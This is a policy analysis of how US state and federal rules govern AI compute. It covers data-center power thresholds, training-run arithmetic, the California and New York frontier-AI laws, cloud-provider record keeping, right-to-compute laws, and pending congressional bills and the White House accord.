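A megawatt threshold measures how fast a site can use electricity, while a training threshold such as 10^26 operations measures the total computation used in training, which a developer can reach quickly at a large site or slowly at a small one.

The length of a training run is the total number of operations divided by the number the site performs each second. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its 16-bit peak, but chips spend some of their time waiting for data. If a developer gets 40% of the peak, or 4 × 10^14, a site with 100,000 H100s performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

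Each H100 draws up to about 700 watts. Doubling this to 1.4 kilowatts allows for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, so the whole site draws about 140 MW. Epoch AI's overhead figures imply 1.5 to 1.7 kilowatts per chip at peak, so the site might need as much as 170 MW. A site with a third of the power, about 47 MW, could produce the same model with about 33,000 chips in about 87 days, but it would fall below the 50 MW threshold in New York's executive order.

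Each GPU in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the same format and draws about 1.2 kilowatts. Under the same assumptions, it performs 10^15 useful operations per second and needs 2.4 kilowatts.

| Chips | Site power | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 140 MW | 29 days |
| 33,000 H100s | 47 MW | 87 days |
| 100,000 GB200 GPUs | 240 MW | 12 days |
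| 19,400 GB200 GPUs | 47 MW | 60 days |

These times assume that every chip works on one training run without interruption. If half the chips were serving users instead, the run would take twice as long. If the developer trained in an 8-bit format, which roughly doubles the peak speed of both chips, the run could take about half as long.

A lower threshold would only partly solve the problem. State definitions of a large electricity customer range from 20 to 100 MW, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Data Centers Legislative Trends* (2026). With GB200 GPUs, a site just under 100 MW would need about 28 days to reach 10^26 operations, and a site just under 20 MW about 139 days. A 20 MW threshold would slow a developer trying to stay below it, but it would also cover many data centers that do no AI training.

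Counting servers isn't a much better way to measure AI compute. The South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) cites analysts who define a hyperscale site as having at least 5,000 servers and 100 MW of demand. If each server had eight H100s, 5,000 of them would hold 40,000 AI chips, while 5,000 ordinary web servers might hold none.

Total electricity use is a better guide than peak demand to whether a site has completed a large training run. On the assumptions above, a 10^26 run uses about 97 gigawatt-hours on H100s or 67 on GB200 GPUs, whether it takes one month or three. If a site with GB200 GPUs reported using only 20 gigawatt-hours in a year, a regulator could be fairly sure that it hadn't completed such a run alone. A site that used 100 gigawatt-hours might have completed one, or it might have used the electricity to run chatbots. Electricity reports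 are therefore more useful for ruling sites out than for identifying training.

### One training run in two states

A developer can also divide a training run between data centers. Microsoft designed its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Georgia, about 700 miles apart, to work together, and announced in November 2025 that it had linked them with dedicated fiber.

In the simplest arrangement, each campus trains its own copy of the model on different data. After every step, the campuses exchange the adjustments calculated for each copy, average them, and apply the average to both copies. The copies stay identical, as if one very large data center had done all the work.

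The distance adds little delay, because light travels 700 miles through fiber in about 6 milliseconds. The amount of data is a bigger problem. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored in two bytes each, would require sending 2 terabytes in each direction at every step. A link carrying 10 trillion bits per second could send that in 1.6 seconds, but one carrying 100 billion bits per second would need 160 seconds. If a step takes 10 seconds, most of the chips on the slower link would sit idle.

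Researchers have reduced this traffic by letting the copies train separately for longer before combining them. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight separate groups of chips and matched the quality of ordinary training with 500 times less communication. Later Google experiments used models of up to 10 billion parameters, which is still small compared with frontier models. The copies diverge between exchanges, so combining them too rarely can make the final model worse.

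Developers may not need this method if they can afford enough fiber. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that a 10-gigawatt training run across sites thousands of kilometers apart was feasible, but it expected developers to build single campuses of several gigawatts first.

A state that counts only the computing inside its borders could miss a large training run. If Wisconsin's campus performed 6 × 10^25 operations and Georgia's performed 4 × 10^25, the run would total 10^26, but neither state would count that many. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Janet Egan, 2025) describes this risk and calls dividing a run to avoid a threshold "compute structuring". A developer might also divide a run because neither site had enough power for all of it.

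Stopping the run would be difficult too. If Georgia shut down its campus halfway through, the Wisconsin campus could continue from its own copy of the model. The remaining work would take about two-thirds longer, because the Wisconsin campus had been doing 60% of the total.

Wisconsin could avoid the counting problem by requiring the company to report the whole training run, including the part in Georgia, as a condition of operating in Wisconsin. The Supreme Court's decision on California's pork law suggests that such a rule wouldn't be invalid just because it affected business in another state. The data center's owner might not know the total, though, so the rule would have to cover the developer.

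### Laws on the building and laws on the developer

California's SB 53 applies to developers. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are extra training that changes how a model behaves. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model would cross the threshold. The wording is less clear on whether a company that modifies another developer's model must count that developer's operations.

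The law has been in force since January 1, 2026. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model when it releases one, and must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

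New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is very similar to California's law but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, according to the codified text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Governor Hochul signed the first version on December 19, 2025 and a rewritten one on March 27, 2026, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes how the rewrite brought the Act closer to California's law.

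The RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. It applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so it can cover a model that a company trains in Texas and offers to New Yorkers. Because the act counts all the training behind a model, splitting a run between Wisconsin and Georgia wouldn't keep it below the threshold.

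Both laws regulate frontier developers, and a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or started training one. Running a data center isn't enough for a company to be covered. If OpenAI trained a frontier model at Stargate Abilene, it would have duties under these laws, but Crusoe (the builder) and Oracle (the hardware's owner) wouldn't. A company that trains frontier models in its own data centers, such as Google or Meta, would be covered because of the training.

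The RAISE Act's registration rules come somewhat closer to covering hardware. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement must list their major owners, New York offices and three contacts, but the act doesn't specifically require chip locations. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", so the office might be able to ask where a company trains its models, although a developer could argue that the specific list limits what the office can ask.

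Both laws rely heavily on what developers report about themselves. California's Office of Emergency Services would not automatically learn from the state's electricity reports that a developer had failed to declare a model. But under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which developers they cover.

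Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, Steptoe reports. In July, the Massachusetts House and Senate each passed a bill with a similar requirement. An auditor could compare a developer's reported training with its cloud bills, but Steptoe's summaries don't mention any duty to do so.

Fines may be too small to influence developers much. The RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If each H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 29-day run described above would cost about $139 million. A developer is more likely to worry about its reputation, or about losing customers who expect it to follow the law.

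Politics may also affect how states write these rules. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) suggests that federal pressure helped shift states toward subjects that President Trump's December 2025 order exempted from its proposed preemption law, including data centers. A state that wanted reports on training runs might therefore put that requirement in a data center law. A court could still treat it as an AI law, because what the company has to do matters more than the label.

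### Cloud companies as record keepers

Cloud companies that rent out AI chips could provide some of the information needed to link a data center to the developers using it. A cloud company knows who is paying for its chips, how many each customer is using and for how long. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that these companies check who their largest AI customers are, much as banks check account holders.

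*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a broader role for compute providers. It argues that they could protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding.

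Providers could do much of this with data they already collect for billing. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days. Even if every chip ran at its 8-bit peak of 2 × 10^15 operations per second for the whole month, the total would be about 5 × 10^25 operations, so the provider could rule out a 10^26 run on those chips without looking at the customer's code. If the customer rented 100,000 chips instead, the provider would need to know more about how they were used. Heim and colleagues think basic technical data would probably be enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference and estimate the training's size.

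Without access to a customer's code and data, providers can't tell what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues suggest that "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden even from the company running the chips, could eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing their code or data. Both this approach and methods for catching customers who disguise training as something else need more research.

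Heim and colleagues deliberately focus on the company that owns and operates data centers instead of on each location. This approach has an advantage over state data center law because a provider can add up a customer's computing across every site it runs. A provider with campuses in Wisconsin and Georgia, for example, can see that the same customer is using both.

A customer that divides its work among several providers is harder to detect. Methods that reduce traffic between sites make dividing the work more practical, so Kryś, Sharma and Egan worry that these methods will make large runs harder to notice and shut down. A regulator could combine the providers' records, but only if each provider identified customers the same way and looked for special-purpose companies with a common owner.

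The role also makes less sense when the provider and the developer are the same company. SpaceXAI, for example, can't independently check training at its own Colossus 2. Both the 2023 proposal and Heim and colleagues would cover in-house computing, so that a company can't escape the rules by saying its own AI team isn't a customer. Regulators would then need auditors or inspectors, because the company would have an incentive to interpret its records in its own favor.

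Making technology companies record keepers and enforcers also has a political drawback. Wu argues that these companies already act as co-regulators of AI and use differences between jurisdictions to advance their interests. The new role would give them more regulatory power, including the power to cut off a competitor that rents their chips.

California nearly adopted such a system in 2024. *SB 1047* would have given duties to anyone operating a large computing cluster, which it defined by the chips' capacity (at least 10^20 operations per second) and the speed of the connections between them. At 16-bit speeds, that is about 100,000 H100s. Whenever a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

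- identify the customer, its means of payment and its business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- keep the customer's access records, and give the attorney general appropriate records on request;
- be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included duties for cluster operators. SB 53 left out those duties, and the California State Assembly's analysis describes it as narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency.

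A state could revive those duties without the rest of the bill. The state could then identify large users wherever they trained their models, as long as the provider came under its authority. It would need to rethink the fines, because an operator would have paid at most $50,000 for its first violation. The federal Stored Communications Act would also limit what providers could report, since it restricts when cloud companies can give customer records to a government without a subpoena or other legal process.

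The federal government tried a version of this under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to cover domestic customers too. The department had proposed rules but not finished them when President Trump revoked the order.

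### Right-to-compute laws

Montana has moved in the opposite direction with its *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which protects the ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes". Those resources include hardware, software, networks and almost anything else that helps process data. The act applies to state agencies, counties and cities, and covers permits and administrative practices as well as written laws.

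Under the act, a restriction that infringes on citizens' rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is close to strict scrutiny, the test that courts apply to laws that discriminate by race or censor particular opinions. Most laws that face strict scrutiny fail it, while zoning rules normally need only a plausible reason to survive in court.

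To defend a restriction, a Montana government would have to identify a public interest "of the highest order" and show that no less restrictive rule would protect it. The act lists some interests that qualify, including preventing nuisances caused by the physical infrastructure of data centers. A county that limited a data center's noise at night would therefore have a good chance of winning. If it banned every data center above 25 MW, it would have to explain why limits on noise and water use weren't enough.

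Some AI safety rules would be easier to defend than others. A duty to report training runs might not count as a restriction, since a company would still be free to use its chips. Requiring a license for training runs above 10^26 operations would be a restriction. Preventing a catastrophe is surely a compelling interest, but the state would need evidence that runs of that size were dangerous and that reporting and testing wouldn't protect the public.

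Montana's act covers only "lawful purposes", so a later legislature might make unlicensed training illegal and argue that the act no longer protected it. The act also doesn't override federal law. Because it is an ordinary statute, the legislature can amend or repeal it, though cities and counties can't. But the act bases the right to compute on the state constitution's protections for property and expression. If Montana's courts agreed that the constitution includes this right, the legislature couldn't repeal it by statute.

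An earlier version of Montana's bill would have required shutdown capabilities for critical infrastructure controlled by AI, but the final act requires only a risk management policy. This is nearly the reverse of SB 1047, which would have required cluster operators to be able to shut down a customer's computing on demand.

No other state appears to have enacted a right-to-compute law. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* describes bills in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota, and one in Idaho that failed to get out of committee. New Hampshire's 2026 bill went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. More bills are likely, because the American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model legislation for state lawmakers, included a Right to Compute Act in a toolkit it published in March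 (Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026)).

Ohio's bill had cleared a House committee by August, but the full House had not passed it, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page. The committee's version of the bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, defines a compelling interest much as Montana does. The bill will expire at the end of December if the legislature doesn't pass it. If a future version became law, developers could use it to challenge the 25 MW limits that Trenton and other Ohio cities adopted in November. The cities would probably answer that the state constitution's home-rule provisions protect their charters.

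## Does a patchwork of state laws help or hinder the regulation of AI compute?

Dividing power over data centers among the states makes AI compute harder to measure, because no office collects all the records. It also makes the rules harder to abolish, which matters while Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. In May, S&P Global (2026) described data center regulation as "fragmenting", with local and tribal authorities asserting control and state utility commissions able to restrict projects.

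Critics of the patchwork want different things. Most companies that complain about it want fewer rules, or at least a single set. People who hope to govern compute worry that few of the states' many rules reveal how the chips are used.

### The case that it hinders

The White House and much of the AI industry want national rules to replace state ones. President Trump issued an order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, and OpenAI had already asked the White House for relief from hundreds of pending state bills. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on developing frontier models for three years. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, says the suspension was meant to avoid fragmentation.

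For compute governance, the bigger problem is that no state has information on the whole industry. The five largest AI campuses are each in a different state, and a sixth state, Mississippi, regulates turbines that help power one of them. An official would have to ask six governments how many chips one developer rented across the five campuses, and none of them appears to collect that figure.

A state can partly solve this by regulating AI developers instead of data centers, as California's SB 53 does. California officials could then learn about a training run in Texas, though only from the developer's own report.

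Thresholds and definitions also differ. A 30 MW data center in California would have to report its electricity use. One in AEP Ohio's territory would face a minimum bill, and the new charter limit in Trenton, Ohio, would forbid one there. New York's permit pause and Texas's rules on disconnecting large customers wouldn't apply to a data center of that size.

Some of these differences make sense. A utility bases its threshold on when a customer would force it to build new equipment, while a town bases its threshold on what residents are willing to live beside. If Congress made both use 25 MW, that threshold would probably be wrong for at least one of them.

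Laws on frontier developers have less reason to differ, since their purposes are much the same. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June draft with the California and New York laws. The draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while the state laws put some duties on smaller ones too. The state laws also count harm as a catastrophe only if it comes from a single incident. The draft had no such limit, so a string of smaller attacks could also count.

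Still, the states have been converging on similar rules without a federal requirement to do so. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that frontier AI bills in California, New York and Michigan shared several core features, and New York has since rewritten its act to match California's more closely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety plans.

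Critics also warn that projects will move to laxer states, although no company has announced that it is moving a project because of the 2026 pauses. A national rule would have the same weakness, because projects could move abroad.

A more serious objection is that most state rules protect electricity bills, water and neighbors, and have nothing to do with whether AI is safe. A company that builds a data center in Pennsylvania instead of New York still trains the same models. Some rules could even make training harder to monitor, because large campuses make AI development easy to find. If every city capped data centers at 25 MW, a company that wanted 1,000 MW would need 40 sites instead of one.

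So far there is little sign of this. Local caps cover a small part of the country, and developers keep building very large campuses outside them. But safety advocates who welcome every local ban should consider how the industry would change if the bans spread.

The last objection is that complicated rules favor the biggest companies. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, has made this argument for years. If following the rules in a dozen states costs $2 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company earning $50 million and 0.02% for one earning $10 billion.

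California and New York try to spare smaller AI developers by reserving their heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller companies that build data centers are more likely to be at a disadvantage. The utility AEP Ohio, for example, requires collateral from financially weaker customers, which is expensive for a new data center developer but easy for Google to avoid. However, a company that can't afford the collateral was already unlikely to build a $38 billion campus.

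### The case that it helps

The best argument for the patchwork is that nobody can repeal it all at once. A president ended the federal duty to report large training runs with one signature. Opponents would have to win over three legislatures to end the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Ohio cities that wrote their limits into their charters can remove them only with another public vote.

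Congress could still override many of these laws with a single act, and the House voted for something close to that in 2025. State and local governments can also be easier for a company to win over than a federal agency. Mississippi's regulators let xAI run its turbines without permits, and a county board with a small staff may have to negotiate with a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

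States can also try out ideas before Congress adopts them. Carnegie Endowment researchers found that controversy over California's SB 1047 helped shift state legislators toward transparency after the governor vetoed the bill. The federal draft of June 2026 then resembled the state laws in many respects.

But state experiments are useful only if somebody measures the results. California's frontier law is less than a year old, New York's starts in January, and nobody has shown that either has made a model safer. Trial and error is also a poor way to learn about disasters so severe that a country must avoid even one.

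Supporters of local limits also argue that these limits slow construction while there is no federal law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. But the slowdown is probably small, according to SemiAnalysis's estimate. Existing campuses are also large enough to train frontier models.

Finally, a national register of AI data centers could be compiled partly from state records, such as Virginia's air permits, Pennsylvania's map of proposed projects, the answers about ownership from Texas's audit, and California's energy reports.

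Combining these records would take a lot of work. The states collect them at different times and for different sizes of data center, and one owner may appear under a different special-purpose company in each state. California can publish its figures only as anonymous totals, so federal officials might need a new law to see individual sites. Even then, the register would list only buildings and megawatts, so the government would still have to require owners to report chip counts.

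State officials have mostly defended their own authority. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to drop the proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and state utility regulators later opposed a national rule on connecting data centers to the grid. The AI industry isn't united on the ban, since Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also opposed it.

AI safety advocates disagree about how much state law they would give up. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the June draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good because it preempts state laws. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept narrow preemption in return for a strong federal framework. The group wants the government to check AI companies'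 safety practices itself until a market of approved private auditors develops.

### People who want a pause for other reasons

Many supporters of a data center pause aren't mainly worried about dangerous AI. The AI Now Institute is a research group best known for criticizing the power of large technology companies. In *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, it supports a national pause until public protections are in place and wants the law to protect state and local rules from preemption. It also cites more than 200 environmental groups that want a national pause and Indigenous groups that want a three-year pause on tribal lands.

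These groups can vote for the same moratorium but disagree about when to lift it. If a developer supplied its own clean power, recycled its water and paid for every grid upgrade, that would answer many of the environmental objections without reducing the risk from the models. Nearby residents would still have to live with noise from the cooling fans even if researchers proved the models safe.

### How could governments coordinate?

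States and the federal government could coordinate in at least six ways, and three of them don't necessarily need Congress.

| Approach | Authority it needs | What it would standardize | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal floor that states may exceed | An act of Congress | Minimum duties, such as reporting large training runs | Companies still face extra rules in some states |
| Full preemption | An act of Congress with clear wording | Every rule on the subject | If the federal rule is weak, states can't make up for it |
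| Federal license for large sites | An act of Congress and an agency to run it | Approval and inspection of large data centers | Developers can build just under the threshold |
| Agreement between states | A law in each member state, and sometimes Congress's consent | Whatever the members agree on | The states with the most computing may not join |
| Joint action by states on one grid | Mostly the existing powers of utility commissions | Contract terms and who loses power first | It covers only electricity, and misses campuses off the grid |
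| Model statute | A law in each state | Definitions, thresholds and reporting forms | Legislatures can change it or ignore it |

The choice between a federal floor and full preemption matters most when a state wants to go further than Congress. Suppose a federal law required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and California later wanted reports of runs above 10^25. California could require them if the federal law were a floor, but not if it fully preempted state law, even if new research showed that smaller models were dangerous.

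Congress already requires companies building interstate gas pipelines to get a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and that certificate can override local zoning that would block the route. A similar federal license for data centers above 100 MW could require every operator to report its chips and admit inspectors. It would also take away some of the local control that residents fought for in November. None of the current proposals appears to include such a license.

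The Constitution requires states to get Congress's consent for compacts, which are formal agreements between states, but the Supreme Court has applied this only to agreements that could increase the states' power at the federal government's expense. States could therefore probably agree to share data center records without consent. Eight states, including Ohio, Indiana and Wisconsin, made a stronger agreement in the Great Lakes Compact, which Congress approved in 2008 and which bans most transfers of water out of the Great Lakes basin.

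States that share a grid have the most practical reason to cooperate, because FERC has mostly let them decide which customers lose power first in a shortage. If Ohio disconnected data centers first and Indiana didn't, a developer might prefer to build in Indiana, even though both states draw on the same scarce supply. Their utility commissions could avoid this by approving the same disconnection terms, if their legislatures gave them enough authority.

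Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code shows that a model statute can spread to every state, but its adoption took a lot of work by lawyers and lenders who wanted the same rules everywhere. AI companies and the residents who oppose them share fewer interests than those lawyers and lenders did. A model law can also work against regulation, as the American Legislative Exchange Council's Right to Compute Act does.

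For compute governance, a minimum federal reporting requirement looks like the most useful of the six options. States are worst at totaling computing across state lines, and Congress could fix that without overriding local decisions about where data centers may go.

### The national moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on March 25, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version with nine cosponsors on June 24. The bill would immediately stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers nationwide.

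Under the federal bill, a site would count as an AI data center if companies used it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It would also count if it had more than 20 MW of capacity and either liquid cooling for its hardware or racks that can receive at least 20 kilowatts each. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so a rack with two of them would meet the rack threshold. A 60 MW site that stored videos on ordinary air-cooled racks probably wouldn't be covered, although New York's pause would apply to it. The federal definition therefore identifies AI computing much better than the megawatt thresholds most states use.

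The ban on upgrades could matter as much as the ban on construction. The definition includes server racks, so replacing old chips with faster ones might count as an upgrade. Under that reading, companies would have to keep running their old chips.

The pause would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. Federal officials would have to approve AI products before release. Workers would have to share in the economic gains, and new data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills, receive subsidies or worsen climate change. Affected communities could approve or reject each project, a power West Virginia currently denies its own communities.

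The Secretary of Energy would publish a quarterly report on every AI data center and could use subpoenas and inspections to check the facts. The reports would cover energy, water, noise, wages and "all financial vehicles", which could reveal who owns a special-purpose company. They would be the closest thing to a national register, but they wouldn't have to cover chips, customers or training runs.

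The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Since hardly any country has such laws, the ban would probably cover most American allies as soon as it took effect. The sponsors want to keep AI development from moving abroad, but a country that makes its own chips or buys them elsewhere could continue developing AI.

The sponsors of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act give mixed reasons for it. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) warns of harm to jobs, electricity bills and "the future of humanity". The matching passage in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) replaces "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability".

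S&P Global analysts thought the bill's broad scope and vague plan suggested "theatrics". The House version went to two committees in June (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill doesn't mention preemption, so stricter state pauses would probably stay in force if it passed.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

The other main proposals in Congress would regulate AI models and their developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim calls "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

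The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly that shift happened. It grew out of the June draft, which included a three-year preemption. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the version that Obernolte introduced in July would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, a Republican, hasn't formally joined it.

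FRONTIER is the least demanding of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations to verify what developers do. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license those organizations under the July version. The Under Secretary could also raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds at which the law applies to a developer.

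Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, also uses independent verifiers but would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would license the model rather than the data center that trained it.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would have to meet federal safety standards and would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed other people. The act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her Republican cosponsor, Celeste Maloy, likes that it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

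SAFE comes closest of the three to governing compute. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, make companies set and follow limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is an obvious input. Suppose a developer's last model took 10^27 operations, and CAISI had it accept a limit of twice that for the next one. If the limit applied to the whole training run, splitting the work between Wisconsin and Georgia wouldn't get the company around it. The company could still build a larger data center to serve customers.

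Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those parts would start in September 2028, and until then regulation would depend mostly on state laws. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

Federal preemption could still return. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would also override state AI laws.

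| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Reach over data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium bill | Introduced in both chambers | Direct: stops construction and upgrades |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised summary published in November | None directly: covers frontier developers and models |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | None directly: requires approval of models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Indirect: could limit the computing used to develop a model |
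| White House accord | Voluntary, with the first deadline on December 31 | None directly: covers companies' internal safety practices |

Other federal proposals would affect data centers more modestly. The June draft included provisions on their energy efficiency, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and would have ordered studies of their security. A framework from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) calls for data center companies to be fully transparent about their energy and water needs. Like most state reporting rules, it would give residents more information about the facility than about the AI running there.

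### The White House accord

The Trump administration has tried to get safety commitments without a new law. On September 29, 2026, AI companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).)

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by a first deadline of December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. None of this limits where the companies build data centers or how many chips they install.

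The auditors could still be useful for compute governance, especially at Google, Meta and SpaceX, which train models in their own data centers. An auditor with access to a company's chip inventory and power bills could check whether the company had failed to report a large training run. Whether the auditors will get that access depends on terms that haven't been published.

The accord also leaves any company that didn't sign free to ignore it. In September, before the signing, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but argued that only legislation could require every company to have them.
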